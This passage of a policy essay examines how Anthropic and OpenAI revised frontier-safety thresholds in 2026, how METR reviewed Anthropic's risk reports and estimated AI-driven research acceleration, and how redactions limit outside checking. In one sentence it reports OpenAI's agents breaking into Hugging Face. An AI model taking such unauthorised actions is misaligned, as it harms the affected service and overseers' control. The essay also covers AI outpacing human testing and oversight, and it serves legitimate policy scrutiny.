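The same revision let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make an unannounced change harder, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A rival's release could also come just after OpenAI has seen an unwelcome result of its own.

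### The February 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy containing these thresholds with version 3.0.

Anthropic attributed the change partly to a "zone of ambiguity", in which some models had clearly approached a threshold but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic applied the relevant safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that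 an uncertain result made a weak case for action.

Anthropic's two further reasons were that governments had moved slowly and come to favour competitiveness over safety, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that higher levels would need. It cited a report in which RAND judged that the strongest security standard, meant to protect against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

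The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, as goals it grades itself on rather than hard commitments. Version 3.0 ended Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, and version 3.1 clarified that it can still pause even when the policy does not require it. In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, with outside review in certain circumstances.

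The rewrite does badly on the four questions. It came after Anthropic knew that its models were close to a threshold. Only the first of the three reasons given for it concerns measurement, and the other two concern politics and feasibility. The old rule was not restricting any model at the time, but it would have applied to the next model judged to have crossed the threshold. The rewrite also weakened the obligations on safeguards. An evaluator following the amendment procedure would have kept both sets of rules for one more cycle and applied the stricter verdict.

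### Flexible goals or a broken promise

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has argued for flexible goals, starting from how little anyone knew in 2023. He says a company that fixes its safeguards years ahead will probably choose some of the wrong ones, then spend effort following its own policy instead of addressing the danger.

A hard commitment can also distort the evaluation. If crossing a threshold forces the company to stop, people judging an ambiguous result may find reasons to say "not yet", or define the safeguards so loosely that the company already meets them. Anthropic says it could have written easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but that doing so would have undermined the purpose of the policy. A softer consequence makes it easier to judge the result honestly.

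If the most careful developer stops alone, its rivals will still build the same dangerous models, with weaker safeguards. The careful developer also loses its influence over laws and industry practice. On this view, an ambitious but achievable goal does more good than a promise nobody could keep, especially if outsiders can see each time the developer misses the goal.

Critics reply that a commitment of this kind is meant to bind a company when it has strong reasons to act otherwise. If a developer can rewrite a rule whenever it is about to apply, the rule only describes what the developer currently intends to do. Employees, customers and lawmakers had relied on the old policy as evidence that a company could restrain itself, and Anthropic gave up the policy's central restraint before it had ever stopped the company from doing anything.

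The critics can cite Anthropic's own account. The company says the old policy led it to build better filters against biological misuse, because it had to comply with ASL-3. Those safeguards were required for launch, and a goal that the company grades itself on is not binding in that way. Anthropic also writes that it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve unilaterally, yet it later gave that difficulty as a reason to withdraw its promise.

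The argument for flexibility is strongest when it concerns what a rule should require. A requirement that no company can meet will lead either to a permanent halt or to a rewrite, and whoever writes the rule should decide which in advance. But the critics are right about how the change happened. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment for models near the thresholds it had already defined, while moving to goals for the levels it had not yet defined. It could also have stated in the 2023 policy that the pause depended on what rivals did, if it believed that.

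### OpenAI and the Critical level

In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the top level in its framework. This level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the 2025 framework, reaching it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

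When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, the verdict in the claim record is "unresolved", and what happens next depends on how OpenAI treats uncertainty by default. If it assumes the model has crossed, the framework requires a halt unless those safeguards are already in writing. If it assumes the model has not, development can continue, and the models that are hardest to test get the lightest treatment. The statement did not move a threshold, and it was more candid than a claim of safety would have been. But any later redefinition of "Critical" would come after the result, so under the amendment rules it should not relax the treatment of the models that prompted the statement.

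### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold for AI research several times. The threshold is unusual because it now depends on how fast a company is improving its models, which no set of tasks given to one model can measure. The danger is that AI speeds up its own development until people can no longer test or control new models in time.

| Version | What counts as crossing |
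|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research work, or can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI doubles the rate of progress, as in "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, meaning progress in overall AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity |
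| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than more computing power or other inputs |

The last row follows the paraphrase of Anthropic's threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is set at twice the *fastest* earlier rate, which is at least as hard to reach as twice the average rate. The word "expects" allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met before any model has demonstrated that rate.

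### How far apart the two readings were

Anthropic said that the clarification in version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance. Readers had pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and the company replied that it did not mean that. But a simple model that Cotra uses shows that the two readings differ greatly.

Effective compute grows in two ways, through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve faster by this factor:

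speed-up in algorithms = 2 + (growth from compute / growth from algorithms)

If compute and algorithms had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. If compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the causes.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. With experiment compute unchanged, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times would therefore require 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the uplift needed today at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times.

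The other reading would have required AI only to double researchers' labour. In the same model, algorithms would then improve √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, overall progress would be (1 + 1.41) / 2, or about 1.2, times as fast. Ruling out that reading therefore raised the threshold from about 1.2 times the old pace to 2 times.

Anthropic may have passed the lower bar soon afterwards. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to that figure, and under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

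The clarification probably stated what Anthropic had always meant. But an outsider who read version 3.0 the other way would have expected the threshold to take effect months earlier. When a developer resolves an ambiguity in its own favour, it should report the verdict under both readings for one cycle, as it would for an amendment.

### METR's review of the February report

Version 3.0 came with a first risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May, with access to some non-public material, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it.

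Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how poorly people judge such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument did not account for the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely. METR recommended better surveys and more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the dangerous ability appears.

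METR still accepted that the risk was very low because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release. METR's own tests had found the model incapable in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. The second version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took these planned changes into account and still found the support inadequate.

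Judging by the two conclusions together, Anthropic reached the right verdict, but its argument could not have shown if the verdict was wrong. The evidence that later supported the verdict was of a kind that arrives too late for a release decision.

### The August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind it than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by then, so the rating depended more heavily on estimates of the pace of progress.

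In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

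Both versions were consistent with a best estimate below the threshold, and the private one gave a reason to think the true figure was even lower. But a reader of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. Reporting only whether the estimate is above or below the threshold makes an inconclusive result look like a pass.

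In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, so agreeing that the risk was low does not settle whether the warning was late.

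### METR's measurement of the pace

On the same day, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

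The main public measurement used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
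| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main interval includes the threshold of 2. Under the claim record's decision rule, the claim that progress was less than twice as fast would therefore be unresolved, and the protections for a crossed threshold would apply. The alternative analyses also fall on both sides of 2, so anyone free to choose among them after seeing the results could have reported either verdict.

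METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated. Some of its apparent acceleration would then not be real, which would favour a figure below 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would give less reason to lower the figure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump, with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Estimates in the company's reports on individual models had been at least 1.5 in September and about 1.7 later. An evaluator who uses only public releases will therefore tend to notice a change of pace late.

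The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of it, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the 80 per cent figure is taken literally, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The main estimate therefore falls short if the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace of progress. Cotra describes the wording as requiring only that the doubling be *plausibly* attributable to AI, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

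METR notes that the baseline rate may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, the comparison would understate AI's effect, because the baseline would already include some of it. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and many of its benchmarks are close to saturation.

### Anthropic's determination in November

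At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it filed an amendment saying it had determined that the threshold was met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. Anthropic based the determination on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, rather than on observations of its current models.

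A day earlier, the company had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's course. But anyone who reads only model reports could miss the more important verdict.

The determination itself was not goalpost moving, because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest in a reassuring result and Anthropic did not wait for proof from a finished model. It also fits the argument for flexible goals and softer consequences, because a company may find it easier to admit crossing a threshold when the admission does not force it to stop. The drawback is that, with the pause commitment gone, the determination did not oblige Anthropic to stop training.

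The timing is harder to defend. If the policy already counted expected progress in July, Anthropic could have made the same determination in August, when its private estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher but was more likely lower, which gave it a reason not to. But it never published a rule for how large or how soon an expected acceleration had to be, so outsiders cannot tell whether new evidence between August and November changed the company's conclusion or whether it had applied a stricter standard in August.

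### What the redactions keep from outsiders

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that best informed them.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they cannot |
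|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Results on the index and how they vary with the analysis | Other measures of the pace, including estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration | METR's rough figure of 80 per cent | The main reasons for that figure |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | The conclusion | Details of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts |

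The last two rows matter most for the threshold, which depends on what caused the speedup and on expected progress. The public can check part of the evidence that a speedup happened, but has to trust METR about why it happened and whether it will continue. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's determination either, because it also rests on expected progress.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how it allocates compute, but METR did not verify that allocation. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined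 a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

Anthropic says the redactions protect information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also a good one, because publishing the methods that doubled a company's pace would help its rivals do the same. Even full publication might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

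Outside access has nevertheless proved its worth, since the public learned how close the August estimate was only because an evaluator had read the private report. A developer could go further without helping its competitors:

- **Report the estimate and its interval**, not only which side of the threshold it falls on. "About 1.97, and possibly above 2" reveals no research method.
- **Let someone else decide disputed redactions**, such as a government institute that can read the full text, so that the company under assessment does not have the final word.
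- **File a hash of the full version and set a date for releasing it.** Details that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years, and readers could then check whether the evidence had supported the verdict.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would reduce the effect of any one evaluator's blind spots or fear of losing access on the overall verdict. But if Anthropic keeps the sole right to redact, the public will have more conclusions to compare but still see little of the evidence behind them.
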